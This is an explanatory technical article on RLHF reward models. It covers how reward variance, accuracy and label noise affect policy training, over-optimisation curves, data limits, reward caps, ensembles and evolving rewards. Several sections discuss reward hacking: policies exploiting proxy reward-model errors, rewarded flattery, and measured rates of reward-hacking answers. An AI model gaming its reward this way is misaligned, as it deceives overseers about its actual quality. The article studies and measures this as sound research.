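$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

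Reward variance is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers that the policy writes independently. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still produce almost no variance if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write.

To see why this slows training, write $\bar r$ for the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the policy gradient, so it equals

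$$g=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(y)-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its length is then limited by

$$\|g\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[r]}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\|^2}.$$

The second factor depends on the network, not the reward. If the likely answers all score about the same, the first factor is close to zero and so is the gradient, regardless of how the answers are ranked.

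Suppose a policy writes four answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.9, and another scores them 0.09, 0.03, −0.03 and −0.09. Both models have the same accuracy, but the variances of their scores are 0.45 and 0.0045, and the second model pushes the policy towards the best answer only a tenth as strongly.

A small gradient at the start wouldn't matter much if it grew quickly during training. Razin and colleagues prove that it can't. When the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the gradient changes slowly. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time that training takes to raise the average reward on a prompt by $\gamma$. Their first theorem is

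$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot\mid x)}[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $\pi_{\theta(0)}$ is the policy before training. The bound holds for the gold reward as well as the proxy. The factor $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum length of an answer and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters.

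If the variance falls to an eighth of its original value, the minimum time doubles, and if it falls to a thousandth, the minimum time is ten times as long. The actual slowdown can be greater. With no KL penalty, dividing every score by 10 makes training take exactly ten times as long, while the minimum time rises by a factor of only 4.6.

A developer can't use the theorem to predict how long a real run will take. $C$ shrinks with the square of the maximum answer length, so for answers of up to 512 tokens the bound involves dividing by more than 260,000. The proof also assumes exact gradients and very small steps. The theorem does establish that no amount of accuracy can make up for a sufficiently low variance.

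Razin and colleagues tried multiplying all the scores by a constant to increase the variance, but in preliminary experiments this didn't change the overall pattern. They point out that a developer has to estimate the gradient from a sample of answers, so when the variance is low, the estimate may be mostly noise. Scaling up the rewards amplifies that noise along with the signal. They suggest training reward models to leave larger gaps between good and bad answers, or combining several so that at least one is likely to separate the answers.

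GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so small score differences count as much as large ones. This should remove much of the problem for a perfectly accurate reward model, but it won't help with an ordinary one whose small score differences are mostly errors.

### A perfectly accurate reward model can train arbitrarily slowly

Their second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to produce a given gain in gold reward, while an almost completely inaccurate one can produce it quickly.

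The slow reward model ranks every answer correctly but keeps all the scores within $1/T$ of one another. The variance is then at most $1/T^2$, and the training time grows at least in proportion to $T$. The fast reward model gives one excellent answer a score of 1 and all the others scores close to zero, in the wrong order. It correctly ranks only the pairs that include the excellent answer, which are 0.2% of all pairs when there are 1,000 possible answers. The policy still learns to write the excellent answer, in a time inversely proportional to that answer's initial probability.

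For best-of-N, by contrast, perfect accuracy is always optimal. A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two accuracy levels. At nearly every level, some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem is not a reason to prefer inaccurate ones.

The proof uses a simplified policy in which each possible answer has its own adjustable parameter. Such a policy learns nothing about one answer from the score of another, and a real language model gives any particular long answer a tiny probability, so "quickly" could still mean a very long time. The inaccurate reward model also correctly identifies the excellent answer, which matters most in this construction but barely raises its pairwise accuracy.

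### The Pythia experiments

Razin and colleagues then tested whether real training behaves this way. They trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO against each of six reward models: the five they had trained on different shares of the policy's own answers, and an artificial one with perfect accuracy and low variance. Each run made three passes over 8,284 UltraFeedback prompts, and they did three runs per reward model. They also trained the policy directly on the gold reward.

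| Reward used in training | On-policy accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Reward model trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Gold reward | 100% | 0.256 |
| Gold reward with compressed scores | 100% | 0.111 |

Training on the compressed reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. Early in training, one of the proxies outperformed training on the gold reward directly.

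Razin and colleagues divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over all prompts and answers. This makes the total variance 1, so each variance in the table is roughly the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For the gold reward, this share is about a quarter. The other three-quarters comes from some prompts getting higher scores than others, which doesn't help the policy choose between answers.

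Razin and colleagues tested which properties of the reward models predict success by correlating them with the gain in gold reward after the first epoch. They repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, with different data for its initial fine-tuning and with a different gold model. The last column uses the average of reward variance and accuracy, where accuracy is the average of on-policy and off-policy accuracy.

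| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on reward model data | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |

The first row supports the view most strongly, and variance did much less well in the repeats. In the third experiment, the five trained reward models all had variances between 0.69 and 0.76, and Razin and colleagues attribute the low correlation to this narrow range. In the fourth, on-policy accuracy predicted the order of the results better than variance did, with a rank correlation of 0.77 against 0.60. The combined measure beat variance alone in every row, though barely in the third.

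The rank correlations imply that each figure in the table is based on six reward models, the five trained and the one artificial. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.07 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.83, and about −0.89 to 0.69 for the correlation of −0.28.

The negative correlation for on-policy accuracy in the first row also depends on the artificial reward model. Among the five trained models, on-policy accuracy and variance have a correlation above 0.99, so their results can't show which of the two mattered. The HelpSteer3 experiment has the same problem, because its more accurate reward models also had more varied scores. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between accuracy and results depends on which reward models are compared.

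Razin and colleagues made the artificial model in an unusual way, multiplying the gold scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts and leaving the rest unchanged. The policy therefore learned from the gold reward on the unchanged prompts and got almost nothing from the others. This confirms that an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly. Changing the share of prompts or the scaling factor made little difference to the result. The experiment doesn't show that developers often encounter accurate reward models with this defect.

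Dividing by the overall standard deviation penalises a reward model whose scores differ a lot between prompts, because it also shrinks the useful differences between answers to the same prompt. As a final check, Razin and colleagues therefore repeated the Pythia-1B experiment after giving every reward model the same average variance within prompts. The original variance still had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain in proxy reward, but only 0.28 with the gain in gold reward. Since the average variance was now equal, the remaining correlation must come from something else, perhaps from how evenly the variance was spread over the prompts.

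All these correlations were measured at the start of training. When Razin and colleagues trained for longer, the gold reward levelled off sooner in training on the proxies than in training on the gold reward itself, and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. They therefore still consider accuracy desirable. A less accurate reward model can give better results when the developer stops after a few epochs, as is common, but its errors do more damage the longer training continues.

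### The best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because the policy determines which answers get scored. A third theorem by Razin and colleagues shows that different reward models therefore work best for different starting policies. The proof uses two excellent answers, A and B. One reward model gives a high score only to A, and the other only to B. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never B will learn quickly from the first reward model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true of a policy that sometimes writes B but almost never A. This holds even if the two policies start out equally good.

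Razin and colleagues tested this with real reward models by training six policies with each of the four public ones. The table shows the average gain in gold reward over three runs, with the reward models ordered by RewardBench score from 90.9 (left) to 65.4 (right).

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
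| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model depends on the policy. With Llama-3.2-1B, choosing the reward model by RewardBench score would have lost about an eighth of the possible gain. But the reward model with the highest RewardBench score was the best for four of the six policies, including all three larger policies. The differences in the last row are within the variation between runs.

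On-policy accuracy also predicts gains in gold reward reasonably well here, but variance predicts them badly. The reward model that produced the largest gain in gold reward had the highest on-policy accuracy for three policies and tied for the highest for a fourth. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and always produced the largest gain in proxy reward, yet it never produced the largest gain in gold reward and produced the smallest for four policies. It correctly ranked only 64–68% of the policies' own answer pairs, while the others correctly ranked about 70–76%. A reward model that scores answers far apart but often ranks them in the wrong order trains the policy quickly towards the wrong thing.

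The training algorithm also matters. When Razin and colleagues used GRPO instead of RLOO on the three smallest policies, RM-Tulu-V2-8B dropped from first place to last with Llama-3.2-1B, although the four results were too close to rank with confidence. With Pythia-1B, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B's gain fell from 0.148 to 0.067, and the reward model with the best RewardBench score became the worst of the four.

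### Finer scores from LLM judges

An LLM judge that marks criteria true or false often gives two answers the same reward, and GRPO then gives them the same advantage. On a rubric with weights 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets only the first criterion scores 0.5, and so does an answer that meets only the other two. Having the judge rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead raises the number of possible totals on this rubric from seven to nearly a hundred.

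Zhang and colleagues compared true/false verdicts with ratings in September 2026. They trained two small Qwen policies with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, sampling eight answers to each, with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. The larger GPT-OSS-120B then graded each policy on two test sets. With true/false verdicts, 26–38% of answer pairs had tied rewards, and in 3–8% of groups all eight answers got the same reward. Ratings reduced ties in all eight training set-ups.

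Test scores are on a scale of 0 to 100. Policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of the 16 comparisons. That could easily be luck, since 16 flips of a fair coin would give at least 10 heads 23% of the time. The split between the two judges is more interesting.

| Judge | Comparisons won by ratings | Average change in test score | Judge's accuracy with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7 of 8 | +1.1 | Lower in 4 of 4 set-ups |
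| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 3 of 8 | +0.4 | Higher in 3 of 4 set-ups |

With the stronger judge, ratings lowered accuracy but improved nearly every result. With the weaker judge, they mostly raised accuracy but lost more comparisons than they won. Taken at face value, this strongly supports the view that accuracy is the wrong measure.

However, Zhang and colleagues had to calculate accuracy differently for the two formats. A true/false verdict is scored as either right or wrong. A rating loses credit in proportion to its distance from the average rating of three stronger models, so a rating that is one point off gets 90% credit. A judge could therefore lose accuracy just by switching to a format where exact agreement is harder. In a smaller test with a 7-billion-parameter policy and judge, ratings again did better in three of four comparisons.

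A second experiment in the same study counts against the idea that fewer ties explain better policies. Judges usually write a critique before giving a verdict. Zhang and colleagues reversed the order, and with the weaker judge the policies improved in all eight comparisons, even though tied rewards became more common in all four set-ups. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on medical questions, ties rose from 36% to 44%, while the score on the medical test set that matched the training data rose from 26.6 to 27.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to the wrong verdict. Giving the verdict first also produced the most accurate judgments in five of eight set-ups, so in this case accuracy was a better guide to policy quality than the tie rate.

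The most extreme case came from asking GPT-OSS-20B for a verdict without a critique. In the medical training of Qwen3-1.7B, tied pairs rose from 35% to 69%, and groups in which every answer got the same reward, which give GRPO no training signal, rose from 6% to 39%. Yet the policy scored 26.2 and 32.3 on the two medical tests, compared with 26.1 and 32.1 when the judge wrote a critique first. The remaining 61% of groups evidently gave the policy enough to learn from.

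## The view that over-optimisation sets the limit

Razin and colleagues found that a reward model's errors do more damage the longer training continues. Some researchers consider this the main effect of reward noise. They think almost any reasonable reward model improves an assistant at first, and that its errors determine how long the improvement lasts and how large it gets. The idea is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

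### From human judges to a gold model

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* provided an early demonstration in 2020. The team used PPO to train a range of policies against an early version of its reward model. They varied the KL penalty, so some policies stayed close to the starting policy and others moved far away, to a KL divergence of about 250. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

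With light optimisation, labellers chose the policy's summaries more often. With heavier optimisation they chose them less often, although the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. The team attributes this to the reward model's limited capacity and the narrow range of summaries in the comparisons it was trained on.

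The same project tried best-of-N with ROUGE, an older metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward models. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs written by the supervised model, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, of pairs written by the policy trained on human feedback. The reward models still agreed with labellers on 62% of the policy's pairs.

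In 2022, Gao and colleagues used their gold model to measure the rise and fall in much finer detail. One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy reward model picked "A sponge" as the best of 10 answers, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. The proxy's pick from 100 answers was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Its pick from 30,000 was a long description of a pothole. The gold model scored that answer at 0.55, higher than "A sponge", so gold scores can be wrong too. Results for single questions are erratic, and the trend is clear only in averages over many questions.

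### Where the peak lies

Gao and colleagues express the distance between the trained policy and the starting policy as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. If the starting policy has a gold reward of zero, these formulas fit the averages well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts the rise. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold at the very start, because its slope is infinite at $d=0$.

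For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results up to $N = 1{,}000$ (a KL divergence of about 5.9). They then tested it up to $N = 60{,}000$ (about 10), and the new results followed the curve.

To find the peak for reinforcement learning, set the derivative of the gold reward to zero:

$$a - b\log d - b = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \log d^* = \frac{a}{b} - 1 \quad\text{and}\quad R^* = b\,d^*.$$

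The next table applies this to three imaginary reward models. The coefficients are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

| $a$ | $b$ | $d$ at the peak | KL divergence at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL divergence where the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 4.48 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 148 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.09 | 55 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |

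Lowering $a$ from 1 to 0.8 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to one of 7 and reduces the highest gold reward by 39%. Raising $b$ from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the peak by the same amount but reduces the highest gold reward by only 24%. If a developer learned to stop at a KL divergence of 20 with the reward model in the first row, then switched to the one in the second row and stopped at the same point, the gold reward would be 0.90, down from its peak of 1.09.

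The curve has the same shape around its peak for every $a$ and $b$. At $x$ times the best distance, the gold reward is

$$R = R^*\,x\,(1-\log x).$$

Stopping at half the best distance keeps 85% of the possible gain, while stopping at twice that distance keeps 61%. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is therefore loses less of the gain by stopping too early than by stopping too late by the same factor. In runs without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. This makes $d$ roughly proportional to the number of steps, so half the best number of steps would give about 85% of the gain.

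The formula also suggests that experiments on noise tolerance might disagree because they compare reward models at different points in training. At $d=1$ the logarithm is zero, so the first and third reward models in the table both give a gold reward of 1.0, and the extra error does no harm. At $d=4.48$ they give 1.79 and 1.12, so the extra error removes more than a third of the gain. The 200-step HelpSteer3 runs by Lv and colleagues may have ended before such a gap opened, but we can't tell from win rates at one point in training.

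### Reward model size, data and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues first varied the size of the proxy reward model, keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the number of comparisons at 90,000. For reinforcement learning, the same value of $a$ fitted every reward model size, and $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. A larger reward model therefore mainly made the peak higher and later. For best-of-N, both coefficients changed with reward model size.

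They suggest that the size of $a$ comes from errors unrelated to quality, which waste part of the optimisation, while $b$ mostly reflects failures on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained on data where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

Next, they kept the reward model at 12 million parameters and varied its training data. More comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, although the coefficients showed no clear trend. They also tested whether two reward models with the same validation loss resist optimisation equally well, even if one reached that loss through size and the other through data. Results for the best of 1,000 answers weakly suggested that they do. If so, a reward model's fit to held-out preferences predicts how much optimisation it can withstand,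 at least when the reward models share an architecture and a source of labels.

The size of the policy made little difference to over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was similar. Shang and colleagues' experiments show that this won't hold for every pair of policies, since the InternLM2 reward model ruined one small policy and gave another the largest gain of all.

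KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-N, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy for the same change in quality. The two methods look more alike at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak quality.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, which developers often rely on to prevent over-optimisation, did not change the curve of gold reward against KL divergence. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on that curve, an effect they call similar to early stopping. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the gold reward. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on training settings, most of which they left at default values.

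Since the labels in these experiments contained no errors, the curves don't show what label noise would add.

### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Four years later, Aouad and colleagues found a rule for the amount of data, where the earlier study had found no clean pattern. If $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may spend, the highest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

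$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

With little optimisation, $K$ is the smaller term and the gain grows with distance from the starting policy. Beyond $K \approx \log M$, the preference data contain too little information to support a larger gain, and further optimisation may reduce the gold reward.

The proof treats the choice of an answer as picking from a pool of random numbers. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers suits any given prompt. Start with the KL budget. A standard inequality from information theory limits the gain of any policy that spends at most $K$. For every positive number $t$,

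$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

Now consider the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so picking one of those gives only the average reward. The policy can at best pick the highest reward among the compared answers that suit the prompt, of which there are at most $2pM$ on average. The maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with their number, and the same minimisation over $t$ gives

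$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}.$$

This limit applies however the developer trains the reward model. Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to it. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare every pair once, which uses up the $M$ comparisons and ranks the answers completely. A policy that chooses the highest-ranked suitable answer then comes within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the limit when $M$ and $K$ are large.

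Returns on data diminish quickly under this law. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, a 37% increase for 500 times as much data. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only 0.69 more KL divergence. These numbers aren't suitable as settings for PPO, because PPO needs far more KL divergence than efficient selection to achieve the same gain.

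The tests used the 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of three sizes. For each of 128 test prompts, Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers from one fixed language model. They searched for the $N$ at which best-of-N gave the highest average gold reward, and repeated this for ten proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The larger datasets also had more varied prompts, which may explain part of the improvement.

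A curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward for the smallest proxy, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. With the two larger proxies and clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicted significantly better than $\log M$. The evidence is therefore strong for very slow growth but weaker for the exact formula. The proof also assumes that gold rewards follow a bell curve, but on four prompts that the researchers examined, they were skewed towards low values.

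### How much label noise lowers the limit

Aouad and colleagues repeated the tests with the Bradley-Terry labels described earlier, 33.6% of which differed from the clean ones. The square-root form still explained about 95–96% of the variation. With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, $\log M$ fitted slightly better, but not significantly. Aouad and colleagues suggest that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out and the predicted pattern to become clear.

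A good fit means that the noisy curve has the right shape, but the curve could still be much lower than the clean one. Aouad and colleagues plot clean and noisy results but don't state the size of the loss. They prove that the loss from noisy labels shrinks to zero as the data grow, but their bound is too loose to give a useful estimate at realistic dataset sizes. With 300,000 comparisons and a noise scale equal to the spread in gold rewards, it would allow a loss of about 30,000 standard deviations.

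The random-flip arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much label noise lowers the limit. If 33.6% of labels were wrong at random, about 9.3 noisy comparisons would carry as much information as one clean comparison, so 300,000 noisy comparisons would be worth about 32,000 clean ones. Under the law, that reduction lowers the limit by about 9% if $p=1$ and by about 14% if $p$ is 1%. The true loss could be smaller, because the wrong labels fall mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality. It could also be larger, because a reward model may learn patterns from wrong labels that more data wouldn't remove. Still, if gains depend only on the logarithm of the amount of data, even noise that wastes nine-tenths of the data need not reduce them severely.

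This reassurance applies to selecting answers. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and a method that gives more weight to sampled answers with higher proxy scores. Neither method trains the policy, so the original language model wrote every answer in the tests. In PPO, the policy can learn to write answers that the original model would almost never have produced, and the reward model's scores for those may be much less accurate. Aouad and colleagues list policy training and human preferences among the next things to test.

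### Noisy labels in PPO

*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), which proposes a method called Collaborative Reward Modeling, includes a small experiment on this question. The researchers trained one reward model on clean labels and another on data with 30% of the labels flipped at random, then used each to train a policy with PPO. They used a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project as the gold standard.

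The gold reward rose throughout training with the clean reward model. With the noisy one, it fell in the later part of training, and the policy moved further from its starting point. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the win rate was 74.3% with the clean reward model and 48.7% with the noisy one. These add up to more than 100%, so the two policies can't have been compared directly with each other. The appendix with this experiment doesn't specify the baseline, but it was probably a set of reference answers, which GPT-4 compares with the policies' answers elsewhere in the study.

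The larger drift is surprising because flipped labels tend to compress a reward model's scores, which should make a given KL penalty keep the policy closer to its starting point. Perhaps the noisy reward model gave high scores to some unusual answers, and the policy moved a long way to produce them. The experiment can't confirm this, but a late fall in gold reward together with greater drift is the pattern expected from over-optimisation.

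It is also the clearest evidence here that label noise can do more harm in PPO than the slow logarithmic law would suggest. However, it compares only two reward models, at one noise rate, and uniform flips reverse many obvious comparisons that people would get right. A developer therefore can't use the 74% and 49% win rates to predict the effect of 10% noise or of ordinary disagreement between annotators.

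The proposed remedy is to train two reward models side by side. In every batch, each model selects the pairs whose labels best match its own scores, and the other model trains on those pairs. With 40% of the HH-RLHF labels flipped, this raised accuracy on RewardBench from 64.4% to 74.4%. In the main policy comparison on helpfulness prompts, a policy trained with the standard reward model won 32%, tied 43% and lost 25%, a net win rate of 7%. The policy trained with the new method won 44%, tied 42% and lost 14%, a net win rate of 30%.

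### Stopping early and capping the reward

The simplest protection is to stop training when the gold reward peaks. A researcher running a simulation can see the peak, but a developer sees only the proxy reward, which usually keeps rising, so the developer must have people or an independent grader compare checkpoints, as OpenAI did in 2020. The right stopping point for one reward model may be too late for another, as the imaginary examples showed. Setting a KL penalty also requires the developer to guess how far the policy can be optimised before the gold reward falls.

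Early stopping also can't raise the assistant's peak quality. If Gao and colleagues are right that the penalty only moves a run along a fixed curve, the penalty can't produce a better assistant than a well-timed stop.

Another option is to limit the reward itself. As before, the ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r/\lambda)$ and divides by a constant. If all rewards lie between 0 and $B$, that constant is at least 1. No answer can then become more than $\exp(B/\lambda)$ times as likely as it was, and so

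$$\mathrm{KL} \le \frac{B}{\lambda}.$$

With $B=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the KL divergence can't exceed 10, however badly the reward model misjudges an answer. Wang and colleagues prove a limit of this order and use $B$ to control how far the policy may move. They also cite Jiayi Fu and colleagues (2025), who recommend rewards that rise quickly at first and then level off, so that an answer with an already high score gains little from a higher one.

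A cap limits the damage from an error, but a low cap can stop the policy from learning enough. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With $\lambda=1$, training on those values raises the neutral answer's share to only 23%, while rewards of 0 for the slanted answer and 3 for the neutral one raise it to 69%.

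Wang and colleagues prove that the best reward within a cap has only two levels, apart from ties. Each prompt has its own quality threshold, and answers above it get $B$ while answers below it get 0. Differences between two good answers therefore no longer affect the reward, which removes one opportunity for over-optimisation. But the proof assumes that the original reward model measures the user's preferences correctly. A noisy model would put some answers on the wrong side of the threshold, making their rewards wrong by the full amount $B$. They didn't use the method to train a policy, so its effect on reinforcement learning remains uncertain.

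### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. The developer can use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. An answer then has to satisfy several reward models, which is harder if they make different mistakes.

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models trained on data with 25% of the labels flipped. When they extended PPO to 10,000 steps with a small KL penalty, the gold reward stayed close to its peak. They conclude that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. Ensembles showed similar benefits for best-of-N and PPO when 35% of the labels were flipped. These results are encouraging under heavy noise, but the reward models were tiny by current standards and the gold reward came from another reward model.

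Whether this carries over to other settings depends on how similar the mistakes are. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse $J$ reward models whose errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. The error of their average score has variance

$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

If five reward models have uncorrelated errors, the variance falls to $0.2\sigma^2$. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to $0.6\sigma^2$, and adding more models cannot bring it below $0.5\sigma^2$.

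Afrin and Shihab then ask how much the average score overstates the quality of the selected answer. If errors have no unusually heavy tails and the reward models have no constant bias on the prompt, the expected overstatement for best-of-N is at most $\sqrt{2v\log N}$. With 16 answers, this bound is $2.35\sigma$ for one reward model, $1.05\sigma$ for five with unrelated errors and $1.82\sigma$ for five whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. The bound rises slowly as N grows, so an ensemble with any remaining error can still lead to over-optimisation.

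Disagreement within the ensemble doesn't reveal the errors that its members share. Suppose every reward model gives flattering answers one extra point. Their scores would be the same if flattery really made answers one point better, so no analysis of the scores can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, and conclude that the developer needs an outside measure of quality or some further assumption. Random errors in that measure can also be mistaken for an error that all the reward models share.

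Tests with flipped labels can show only a limited amount about ordinary reward models, because random flips don't favour any particular kind of answer, whereas human annotators may all favour longer or more agreeable ones. Afrin and Shihab cite experiments by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not remove failures that all members shared. The ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward-model training.

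### Updating the reward during training

Instead of making one reward model last longer, a developer can replace it as the policy changes. New comparisons then cover the answers that the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal parts and training a new reward model for each. If every new reward model has the same $a$ and $b$ and the distances add up, the gold reward rises by

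$$b\,d\log k.$$

If training with the first imaginary reward model stops at its original peak, one refresh halfway would raise the gold reward from 1.79 to about 3.0. This estimate is almost certainly too optimistic. Under the formula, the gain would grow without limit as training is split into smaller parts, but Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail below some minimum distance. Refreshing also leaves $a$ unchanged, so it doesn't remove the errors that slow progress from the start.

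In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested frequent updates to the reward on creative writing and role-play, which are close to open-ended chat. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using a larger language model as the judge. Every five training steps, an AI agent examined recent answers and their scores for signs that the reward was failing. It then proposed several changes, which could be to the criteria, how the judge scored them or how the scores were combined. The system tried each proposal on the same recent answers and adopted the best one only if it improved on the current reward.

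Three other language models graded the final policies on a writing benchmark and a role-play benchmark. Li and colleagues also checked the answers for predefined patterns of reward hacking, which they hadn't disclosed to the agent.

| Reward used in training | Writing score | Writing answers with reward hacking | Role-play score | Role-play answers with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
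| One fixed rubric per task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
| A fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| Reward revised during training | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

With fixed rubrics, writing improved slightly even though reward hacking nearly doubled, and role-play got slightly worse. The revised reward gave the best scores on both tasks, with less reward hacking than in the starting policy, but it beat fixed rubrics in writing by less than a point. The role-play result also held for a larger policy, Qwen3-8B. Its role-play score fell from 64.5 to 62.0 with fixed rubrics for each prompt and rose to 66.4 with the revised reward.

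The benefit evidently came from changing the reward as the policy changed, not from the agent eventually designing a better reward. When Li and colleagues used the final version of the reward unchanged from the start of a new run, the writing score was 56.3 and the role-play score 60.6, about the same as with the fixed rubrics.

Updating the criteria alone wasn't enough. When Li and colleagues restricted the agent to those updates, the role-play score was 61.2. Two earlier methods that adapt their criteria to the policy's answers scored 59.6 and 58.6, below the starting policy. One of them scored this low even though its rewards varied more than twice as much within a prompt as the new system's.

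## Which reward errors do the harm

Supporters of the four views often have different reward errors in mind. Some errors only waste part of the training, while others push the policy towards bad answers. Ranking accuracy does not distinguish between the two. A simple model of random error gives a baseline for the damage.

### Selection on a noisy score

Suppose the gold rewards of a policy's answers to a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, and the proxy reward adds independent Gaussian error with standard deviation $s$. The correlation between proxy and gold is then $r = 1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$.

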